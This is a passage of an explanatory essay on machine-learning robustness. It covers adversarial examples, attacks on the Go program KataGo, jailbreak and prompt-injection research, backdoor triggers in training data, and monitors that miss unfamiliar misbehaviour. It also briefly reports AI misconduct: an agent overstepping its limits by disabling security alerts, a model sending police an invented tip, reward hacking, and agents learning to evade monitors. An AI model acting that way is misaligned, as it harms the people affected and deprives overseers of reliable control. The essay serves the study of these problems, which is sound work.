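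The formula also implies that resisting attacks requires very low failure rates. To double the distance to the nearest error, the classifier would have to cut its error rate in the same noise from 1% to less than two in a million.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used a gradient-based search to find the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained either ordinarily or on noisy pictures, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most pictures lay close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The adversarially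 trained network fit the formula least well, with errors farther away than predicted.

### A bound for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this argument to boundaries of any shape. For a given share μ of noisy pictures that the classifier gets wrong, the fewest other noisy pictures lie close to an error when all the errors are on the far side of one flat boundary. If the errors instead form scattered pockets or thin sheets, more pictures lie close to an error. So if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

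In the example above, half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's design or training. Engineers can increase that distance only by reducing the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues tested five networks and found all of them already close to the bound, so rearranging the errors would have increased the distance only slightly. They calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the typical distance to the nearest error to exceed 5.

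The theorem applies to noisy pictures, but an attacker usually starts from clean ones. A network could in principle make no errors close to any clean picture and still make them farther out, where the noise lands. For example, the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues withstands small changes to clean digits, but in noise with σ = 0.3 it gets 78.2% right, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. The half-space model does not fit this network, which seems to have learned to resist small changes by applying a cut-off to pixel brightness. For clean pictures, then, the link between errors in noise and vulnerability to attacks is strong but has known exceptions.

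### Training for one failure and testing for the other

If the two kinds of failure share a cause, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the severity levels.

| Training | Whole benchmark | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
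|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training greatly improved robustness to noise and blur, although it wasn't designed for either. Training on noise also gave some protection against small attacks. But in fog, adversarial training nearly tripled the error rate, from 9.6% to 27.3%. An engineer who used it to protect a road-sign classifier from attacks could therefore make the classifier more dangerous in fog, even while its average benchmark score improved.

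Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) ran their own experiments for *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* and concluded the opposite, that robustness to attacks and robustness to common disturbances are independent. The table suggests that careful researchers can disagree because the answer depends on which disturbances they include. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies conditions under which adversarial changes to the training data raise robustness to distribution shift, whereas earlier work had found that adversarial training lowers it.

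Accidental changes can also be nearly invisible. Ford and colleagues added strong noise to ImageNet pictures, and a network trained on noisy pictures got 57% of them right. It got 10% right when they saved the same noisy pictures as JPEG files, a standard photo format, even though the two versions look almost the same to people.

### Where the errors lie

A shared error set could still contain two very different kinds of mistake. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built an artificial task to compare them. Each picture shows a random curve, and a network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curves from lists of parameters and computes the right answers, so all 66 million training pictures were correctly labelled. Kindermans and Staats could also measure a picture's difficulty by changing its parameters until the right answer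 changed. If a tiny change was enough, the picture lay close to the true boundary between the classes.

The trained network classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. 53% of its ordinary errors were within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all pictures. Many of these errors were on curves whose crossing is hard for people to spot. Kindermans and Staats then made adversarial changes to the pixels that are very hard to see, and accuracy fell to 12.86%. The resulting errors were not concentrated near the true boundary. The attack worked on nearly any picture, including curves with a large, obvious loop.

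When the attack could change only the drawing parameters, every altered picture was still a properly drawn curve and so stayed on the data manifold, the set of all pictures the program can draw. Accuracy was still 94.8% at the most damaging of nine attack sizes. This attack caused over 90% fewer errors than the pixel attack, and the errors that remained tended to be on difficult pictures. This is good evidence that rare failures and adversarial failures are separate problems. The network's ordinary errors were mostly on hard pictures, while the pixel attack made it fail on easy ones by adding something that no properly drawn picture contains. A larger test set of ordinary curves would reveal almost none of the errors that the pixel attack caused.

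Their next experiment, however, supports the view that rare and adversarial failures are one problem. They trained the network on pictures with random pixel noise, which made slightly altered curves a normal part of its training data. This removed most of the adversarial errors, raising accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly difficult cases.

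This result may not extend well to photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the pictures, and doubled the length of the attack to match, accuracy under attack was 88.52%. They also note that training on noise had protected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks much less, and that there is no unlimited supply of correctly labeled photographs.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why attacks succeed on almost any photograph. They started from pictures of pure noise and altered each one until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% sure that it showed, for example, a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Because the images that the network confidently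 labels "cat" extend in nearly every direction, some of them lie close to nearly every picture, and an attacker can reach one with a small change. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied in fewer directions resisted attacks better, but even for the most robust network, these images varied in far more directions than real photographs do.

### An attacker who repeats what works

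Even if adversarial and ordinary errors all came from the same flaw, an attacker could make that flaw cause errors far more often. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial high-dimensional task on which a network had an error rate below 10⁻⁸, or less than one error per 100 million inputs in ordinary use. An attacker could still reliably find errors, and could then make the network fail nearly every time by repeating one of them.

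The search can be simple. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that tells users whether a photograph shows a hot dog. These users apparently had no special knowledge of machine learning, and some succeeded with a plain picture of a granola bar or a traffic cone. They exploited the kind of ordinary errors that a test set would contain.

Attackers can also create inputs that would hardly ever occur by accident. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Natural inputs activate few concepts at once, which keeps this interference small. An attacker can combine concepts in ways that natural data never does, making the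 interference large enough to change the network's answer.

### Three cases on the border

The two kinds of failure are usually called *accidents* and *attacks*. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), a catalogue from Microsoft, separates them by intent, classing a failure as intentional if an active adversary is trying to subvert the system. For someone estimating risk, it matters more whether anybody chooses inputs in response to how the system behaves. The two criteria usually, but not always, sort failures the same way.

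Suppose a teenager spray-paints a stop sign for fun, and a driverless car's sign-recognition system misses it. The sign is a rare input but not an adversarial one, because the teenager meant to deface it, not to make the system fail. Engineers can estimate how often graffiti appears on signs and photograph painted signs for training. If the teenager then sees a car drive past the sign without stopping and paints the same pattern on ten more to make other cars miss them, those signs are adversarial, even though they may look exactly like the first.

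Suppose an attacker buys a list of 500 jailbreak wordings and tries them on a language model in random order. The attack is deliberate, but its inputs come from a fixed distribution. If two of the wordings always work and the rest always fail, the success rate is 0.4%, and a developer with the same list can find and fix both failures. For testing purposes, this attacker is more like a natural source of rare failures, such as snow, than an adaptive adversary. That changes once the attacker drops the 498 wordings that failed and keeps sending the other two, which raises the success rate to 100% without any new inputs.

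In the third case, a user with a legitimate question accidentally words it in a way that draws a harmful answer. There is no adversary, and the developer can estimate how often such accidents will happen. If the user posts the wording online, it may soon be on an attacker's list of prompts. The model receives the same text from both people and the repair is the same, but suspending the account makes sense only for the attacker.

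In all three cases, an accident can become an attack, or a harmless list can become dangerous, even if the system and the inputs stay the same.

### How European law divides them

The European Union's AI Act separates the two by intent for high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices or those used to decide university admissions. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit the systems' vulnerabilities, and it mentions adversarial examples by name. Paragraph 4 applies if a hospital's new X-ray machine produces pictures that confuse a diagnostic program, and paragraph 5 applies if somebody alters an X-ray to obtain a false diagnosis. By the same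 test, the first painted sign and the accidental wording would belong under paragraph 4, and the bought list under paragraph 5, even though its user does not adapt.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, call this split between robustness and cybersecurity artificial. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds counted resistance to attack as part of robustness, but the Commission's first draft moved it to cybersecurity. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity to cover both intentional and unintentional causes. A certificate under that law can count as proof of meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, so one procedure now involves two definitions of cybersecurity.

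Nolte and colleagues also read "as resilient as possible" as stricter than plain "resilient". They suggest that lawmakers may have expected more where providers have more control, and a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over attackers. This is a reasonable basis for assigning blame, but it does not reflect the size of the risk, since an attacker can repeat a failure that would otherwise happen once. Only paragraph 4 requires organisational measures as well as technical ones, yet defending against an adaptive adversary depends heavily on organisation, because somebody has to notice a new attack and respond to it. Other provisions partly fill this gap by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to take organisational measures.

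Neither paragraph applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to detail the requirements were late.

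### Shared and separate remedies

The table shows how far common measures work for each problem.

| Measure | Rare inputs | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on noise or on small attacks | Helps with noise and blur, can do harm in fog | Helps against small changes |
| More varied natural data | Helps with the conditions it includes | Does little against changes that never occur naturally |
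| Backup systems | Help if they fail independently | Help if the attacker cannot fool them all |
| Estimating a failure rate | Works while the distribution stays the same | Works only for a fixed list of attacks |
| Searching for the worst input | Finds weak spots but not how often they matter | Measures the relevant risk, if the search is good enough |
| Query limits and account suspensions | Have no effect on the weather | Make the attacker's search slower and dearer |

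Training is the most promising shared remedy, but training against one kind of disturbance doesn't always protect against others. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the numbers inside a network, shaped to match the disturbance that altered pictures cause there. Noise modelled on one attack could also protect against other attacks, but noise modelled on one natural change protected poorly against other natural changes. Engineers therefore still have to train and test a sign reader separately for fog, glare and snow, whatever defences they use against attackers.

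Some tests are useful for both problems. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken and found that none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test takes much less work than a thorough attack and would have cast doubt on these defences before anyone relied on them. However, passing it is only weak evidence that a defence will withstand an adaptive adversary.

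Backup systems also help with both kinds of failure, but the choice of backup matters more against an attacker. In artificial tasks, Stevinson and colleagues found that the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks represented concepts more similarly. Training on similar data produces such similarity, so a second sign reader trained on the same photographs may miss the same taped sign. Hendrycks suggests comparing the pictures from a car's cameras, because an attacker would then have to keep all of them consistent. A map of known junctions is even harder to defeat with tape, and it works equally well when snow covers the sign.

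## Whether more capable systems become robust without separate work

Researchers disagree about how much of the robustness problem better learning will solve. Suppose a car manufacturer's sign reader fails in snow or when there is tape on a sign. The manufacturer could spend a year adding maps, backup systems and adversarial training, or it could make the reader better at reading signs in general and expect those failures to disappear as a result.

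### Three positions

Optimists expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable. Many failures are mistakes, and a system that has properly learned what a stop sign is should make fewer of them, whether snow or a vandal has altered the sign. Leike and colleagues similarly argue that training on reward pushes agents to overcome robustness problems. Customers also push for robustness, since they don't want a car that misses stop signs or an assistant that forwards private email to strangers.

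Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on safe and robust AI, rejects the division between ability and robustness. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli said that machine learning and the robustness problem "are not different from each other". Training examples only partly specify what people want, so everyone who trains a system has to ask how it will behave beyond them. Kohli also disagrees that safety takes effort away from the real work. In Kohli's analogy, someone driving one kilometre will probably arrive safely without a seatbelt, but someone driving around the world should wear one. Robustness still takes work, however. Kohli's example of success is the operating system, which now rarely crashes because people spent two or three decades on testing and formal verification.

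Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute, expect worst-case performance to keep lagging behind average performance. They accept that greater capability often improves robustness, and that someone may find a much better defence. But attackers also benefit from progress, and impressive systems have so far proved exploitable when someone tried hard enough. On this view, safety plans should assume that any AI system can be fooled, including those used to check other systems.

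### Rate, cost and exposure

These positions are hard to compare because "more robust" can mean that failures become rarer in ordinary use, or that an attacker needs more resources to find one. Neither improvement guarantees less total harm, since use and stakes may grow faster than robustness improves.

Suppose an assistant that pays bills sends money to the wrong account once in 100,000 payments, and makes 10 million payments a day. Its successor fails only once in a million payments, and sells so well that it makes 300 million a day. The daily failures are

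10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 300

The failure rate has fallen tenfold, but the number of failures has tripled. If people also trust the new assistant with payments five times as large, the daily loss is 15 times as high. Losses grow whenever growth in use times growth in stakes exceeds the improvement in the failure rate.

The new assistant can still be a good product even if total failures rise. Each customer is ten times safer per payment, and people paying the same bills by hand might make more mistakes. Similarly, Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate fell, which doesn't justify returning to the older software. The total matters to those who handle the failures, such as a bank's fraud department.

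For attacks, the corresponding comparison is between the cost C of finding a weakness and the gain v from each of the k systems it works on. The attack pays if

kv > C

If finding a weakness in an assistant costs $1,000 and earns $5 from each of the 100 companies using it, the attack earns only $500, and nobody motivated by money will bother. If better defences raise the cost to $10,000 but 10,000 companies now use the assistant, the attack earns $50,000 and becomes profitable even though the weakness is ten times as expensive to find.

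### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

Early results on image classifiers were evidence against the view that more capable systems become robust without separate work. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet photographs and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool with small changes to the images.

In the same year, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some tasks no classifier can avoid this trade-off. Their task resembles the stop-sign example with a clear outline and a faint brightness pattern. One strong feature indicates the right answer with probability p. Many weak features are nearly useless one by one but almost perfect together, and an attacker can reverse them with small changes. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at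 most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can get no more than 19% of attacked inputs right.

The reason is that some attacked inputs look exactly like ordinary inputs of the other class. For example, if an attacker reverses the weak features of a stop sign with a clear outline, the classifier receives the same numbers as it would for a different object whose outline happens to mislead. Inputs with misleading outlines make up 5% of the ordinary ones, so a classifier that errs on 1% of all ordinary inputs errs on at most a fifth of these. It classifies at least four fifths of them correctly, so it must misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. A larger network or more data can't help, because the proof covers every classifier.

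Real photographs may not be like this. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people seem to be both accurate and robust. They found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when training examples were scarce, but lowered it on larger training sets.

Later work has improved the trade-off but not removed it. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust networks for CIFAR-10 became more accurate on both unaltered and attacked pictures, so improving one doesn't always worsen the other. But those networks all had adversarial training, and all 186 robust models in Bunzel's comparison were still less accurate on unaltered pictures than undefended models were.

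Larger networks and more data improve adversarial training, but very slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that known methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match human performance on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images, which would take 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Without more efficient methods, a manufacturer that relies on scale alone to protect its sign reader will wait a long time.

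### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go should favor the optimists' view much more. Opponents look for weaknesses in every game, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any person, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, expected the program KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. The number of search steps per move, called visits, determines how strongly it plays.

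Wang and colleagues trained an opposing program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to its parameters. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win. Its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary learned to play in a way that led KataGo to end the game too soon, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

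The researchers then blocked that trick and trained another adversary, which lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures it. This adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, and 72% at ten million visits. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, so it wins by exploiting one weakness rather than by playing well. Human experts have learned the trick and used it against several Go programs.

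Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the known attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of network.

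| Repair | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from known attacks, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same with newer attacks added, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on a known attack protected KataGo against that attack, and the version trained over the nine rounds usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. New adversaries still won, mostly with variations on the ring. These variations look like the same trick to a person, and a novice can learn to avoid them all.

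The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't improve it. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as repairing them. But that adversary still needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat.

The Go results are strong evidence that superhuman average performance is not enough for robustness. They are weaker evidence about how easily other systems can be repaired. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the ring-shaped groups of stones that the attacks exploit. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people learns from more varied data, but its attackers also have more options, because they can write anything they like, while a Go player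 can only place a stone or pass.

### Larger language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters to classify texts, then attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to each text. Without defensive training, whether larger models were more robust depended on the task. In one model family, the attack's success rate on film reviews fell from nearly 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one over 50 times smaller.

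Adversarial training had a much more reliable effect. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker put the adversarial string slightly before the end of the text, but no model performed well when the string came at the beginning.

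Howe and colleagues then compared how the computing power needed for attack and defence grows. At every model size, doubling the computing power used for adversarial training less than doubled the amount an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. An attacker who matches each doubling therefore gains an advantage. This advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think that defenders of very large models could eventually have the advantage. Their largest models were small even at the time, so this is a long extrapolation.

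Attackers can also use better models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and their success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A new model may therefore resist attacks by last year's models but become easier to jailbreak once attackers can use equally capable ones. If human testers find fewer failures in each new model, the models are probably becoming safer against people like those testers, but not necessarily against someone using an equally capable model.

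### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) tested whether this helped two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks they had not been specifically trained to resist. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to induce a particular wrong answer. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in a web page.

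This is the best experimental evidence for the view that more capable systems become robust without separate work. More reasoning also improves answers to ordinary questions, so the models became both more accurate and more robust on these tasks.

Longer reasoning did little to protect against reworded harmful requests. An automated attacker soon succeeded at every level of reasoning, usually by removing obvious signs of bad intent from the request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, since answering the reworded request may not break the developer's policy. If they are right, the remaining problem is how the rules are specified, and longer reasoning won't settle what an ambiguous rule means.

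Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so its standard error is over 20% if attempts succeed independently. The increase is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than a doubling. Testers succeeded at every level, so longer reasoning did not prevent attacks.

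Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models and found similar gains. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that the model QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. But if an attacker can read the reasoning, every extra token is another chance to reveal something secret or harmful. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to under 20%. This drop is serious if the reasoning contains a password, but matters much less if the attacker only wanted to change the answer.

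*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training, and that differences in model size don't explain this. Capability and defensive work then reinforce each other, which fits Kohli's view better than the hope that capable models will become robust without separate work.

### Successive versions of one model

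Comparisons of successive commercial models show large improvements. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mainly with prompt injections. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defending models for resisting them and finishing their tasks, so each side trained against an improving opponent. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios from an earlier competition, GPT-Red succeeded less often against each later version from GPT-5.3 onwards, and less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6.

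These versions also became more capable, but OpenAI had used earlier forms of GPT-Red in training every version since GPT-5.2, so the comparison can't separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of training with GPT-Red. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The company clearly had a commercial reason to improve robustness, as the optimists predict, and it put a very large amount of separate work into doing so.

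The Go experiments give another reason to treat the 4% figure with caution. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Go, a program that had trained on an adversary's attacks usually won until someone trained a new adversary against it. GPT-Red could try out and revise attacks on GPT-5.6 during the test, which made the test harder than a replay of old attacks, but it had not trained at length against that model. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved" and plan to keep training stronger attackers.

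### Findings that would favour each position

To test the optimists' view, researchers could take models that differ in ability but have had no adversarial training, and train a new attacker against each. If the effort needed for a successful attack rose steadily with ability, and faster than attackers' tools improved, separate work on robustness would matter less and less. The arithmetic tests with longer reasoning support the optimists' view, but the results from KataGo and the undefended spam classifiers count against it.

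Kohli's view gains support whenever a method improves both a system's robustness and its performance on its ordinary task, because engineers then have no reason to leave the method out. Longer reasoning often improves both. Adversarial training usually maintained or improved the accuracy of Howe and colleagues' text classifiers on unattacked texts. Image classifiers remain the main counterexample. Attack success rates cannot refute the part of Kohli's view that concerns how companies should organise their work.

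FAR.AI's expectation would look much stronger if outside teams trained new attackers that reliably beat GPT-5.6 or its successors using a few per cent of the defender's computing power. It would look weaker if several well-funded teams tried this and failed. Even then, someone would have to count the successful attacks in real use and measure the losses they caused, because losses can rise while the success rate in tests falls.

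## Where robustness meets specification and assurance

People have to agree on which of a system's answers are failures before they can count its accidents or the successful attacks on it. Suppose 20 of the sign reader's 10,000 test pictures show a stop sign that has fallen onto the verge, and the sign reader ignores all 20 and misreads ten of the other pictures. Its error rate is 0.3% if its specification is to report every stop sign in view, but 0.1% if it should report only standing signs. In the second case, training it to report the fallen signs would make it worse.

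Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raises this problem for language models. Kinne discusses a paper by Anthropic researchers on whether models fail consistently or erratically when they attempt the same problem many times. The researchers acknowledged that their measure needs "well-defined targets", which they took from benchmark answers. Kinne objects that organisations using AI in open-ended work often have no such targets. Lacking them limits what these organisations can measure, but even a partial specification allows them to count some failures. For example, a car hitting a child is clearly a failure, even without a complete definition of good driving.

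Dividing safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance works well when a failure has one clear cause. Some failures are harder to classify, and for these it helps to ask what people specified, what changed before the failure, and who could have noticed.

### Reward hacking against a learned reward model

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

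The reward model is most accurate on answers similar to the ones that people compared. But training changes the language model's answers and makes any kind that the reward model overrates more common. Although nobody intends an attack, training finds and exploits the reward model's errors much as an adaptive adversary would.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. When they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, that model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores for the same answers rose at first and then fell.

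One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the language model's usual ones by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

and found that the gain in the large model's score closely followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 points, the best of 150 gains 1.00, and the best of 60,000 only 0.66. Beyond about 150 answers, further selection mostly finds answers that the small model overrates. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, and larger reward models gave better results.

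The language model has a specification problem here, because its reward differs from what people want. The reward model is specified to agree with people but stops doing so on unfamiliar answers, which is a robustness problem. The training score doesn't reveal either problem, so someone has to compare it with fresh human judgements.

Developers can address the reward model's robustness problem by asking people to compare the new answers and retraining the reward model on those comparisons, which resembles adversarial training. They can also stop training the language model early, or penalise it for moving far from its original answers. The experiment doesn't show how well these remedies work when human judges are inconsistent or easy to flatter, because it used the large reward model as the judge, and fatigue and flattery didn't affect that model's scores.

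### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system may fail to adopt a goal even if its designers specify the goal correctly. The paper cites, among other evidence, work on goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues (2022). In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster attacks it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one attacking monster. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once the monsters have gone.

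Shah and colleagues trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps, usually too short for the agents to get rid of the monsters. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents kept seeking shields when no monsters remained. Agents trained in long episodes learned to switch to apples.

The reward was correct throughout, so this is a robustness problem by the gridworld test of comparing R with R*. But the agent could still navigate the grid and collect things well. It had learned to value shields in themselves, and in a 25-step episode that goal produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended one. A few long episodes would have revealed the difference, but even a million more short ones would not have.

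One could also call this a specification problem. The reward function covers every situation, but the training episodes gave the agent evidence about only some of them. If the specification includes the training data, then it did not define what the agent should do in a world without monsters. This fits Kohli's view that training examples only partly specify what people want. Whichever name they use, the engineers should train the agent in more varied conditions.

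### An unclear rule or a rule misapplied

When a chatbot gives a harmful answer to an oddly worded question, its developer can show only the question to several people who know the company's policy and ask what the right response would be. If they agree, the rule is probably clear and the chatbot misapplied it. If they disagree, the developer has to settle the rule before training the chatbot further, because otherwise the training would only teach it the opinion of whoever labelled the examples.

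OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an incident for which this test works fairly well. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. The user could have been more precise, but few people would have interpreted it that way, so this looks mainly like a robustness failure.

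Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a harder case. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to create and run examples of interactions with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in the form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. The message was classified as spam and never reached the investigation. The model's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms.

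The written specification had a gap, but the model also failed to apply the obvious principle that it must not send the police a false tip. Longer lists of prohibited actions help, but no list can cover every web page. Developers therefore have to rely partly on the model to extend a general rule to cases they haven't listed, and when that goes wrong, the fault is in both the rule and its application.

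The rule behind a safety test can be wrong too. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score very well on a test that counts refusals but leave people in crisis without help.

### A trigger planted on purpose

Suppose someone who labels pictures for the sign reader adds a few hundred pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled "no stop sign". The trained reader recognises ordinary stop signs but misses any with a yellow square. A hidden behaviour that responds to a planted trigger is called a backdoor.

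The sign reader behaved as it was trained to, so by changing the training data, the attacker changed part of its specification. Judged by what the manufacturer wanted, the sign reader fails on a rare input, which becomes an adversarial one once the attacker starts putting yellow squares on signs. People who check the labels before training have the best chance of noticing the problem, because the test score may look normal afterwards.

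Dalrymple and colleagues warn that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. In a language model, the trigger can be a piece of text. If it is a specific sequence of ten lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, and a test of a billion random sequences has about a 1 in 141,000 chance of including it. An estimated failure rate near zero would be correct for ordinary users, but the person who knows the sequence could still cause the failure.

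More varied training data helps with the shield-collecting agent but would do little here, because the new pictures are unlikely to include yellow squares. The manufacturer needs to control who can change the data and to record the changes. CSET classed attacks on training data under robustness in 2022, but much of the work of defending against them is assurance, and it has to begin before there is a model to test.

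### Tests and monitors that fail on unusual inputs

Assurance needs robustness because the tools that check AI systems can fail on unusual inputs too. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of an agent's misbehaviour of familiar kinds, but only 20% of unfamiliar kinds. If 10% of the misbehaviour is unfamiliar, the monitor misses

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089

or about 9% of it, and nine tenths of what it misses is unfamiliar. A test made up of familiar cases would put the monitor's miss rate at 1%. If the developer then trains the agent to avoid alarms, the agent may learn to misbehave in the ways the monitor misses, just as a language model learns to exploit a reward model.

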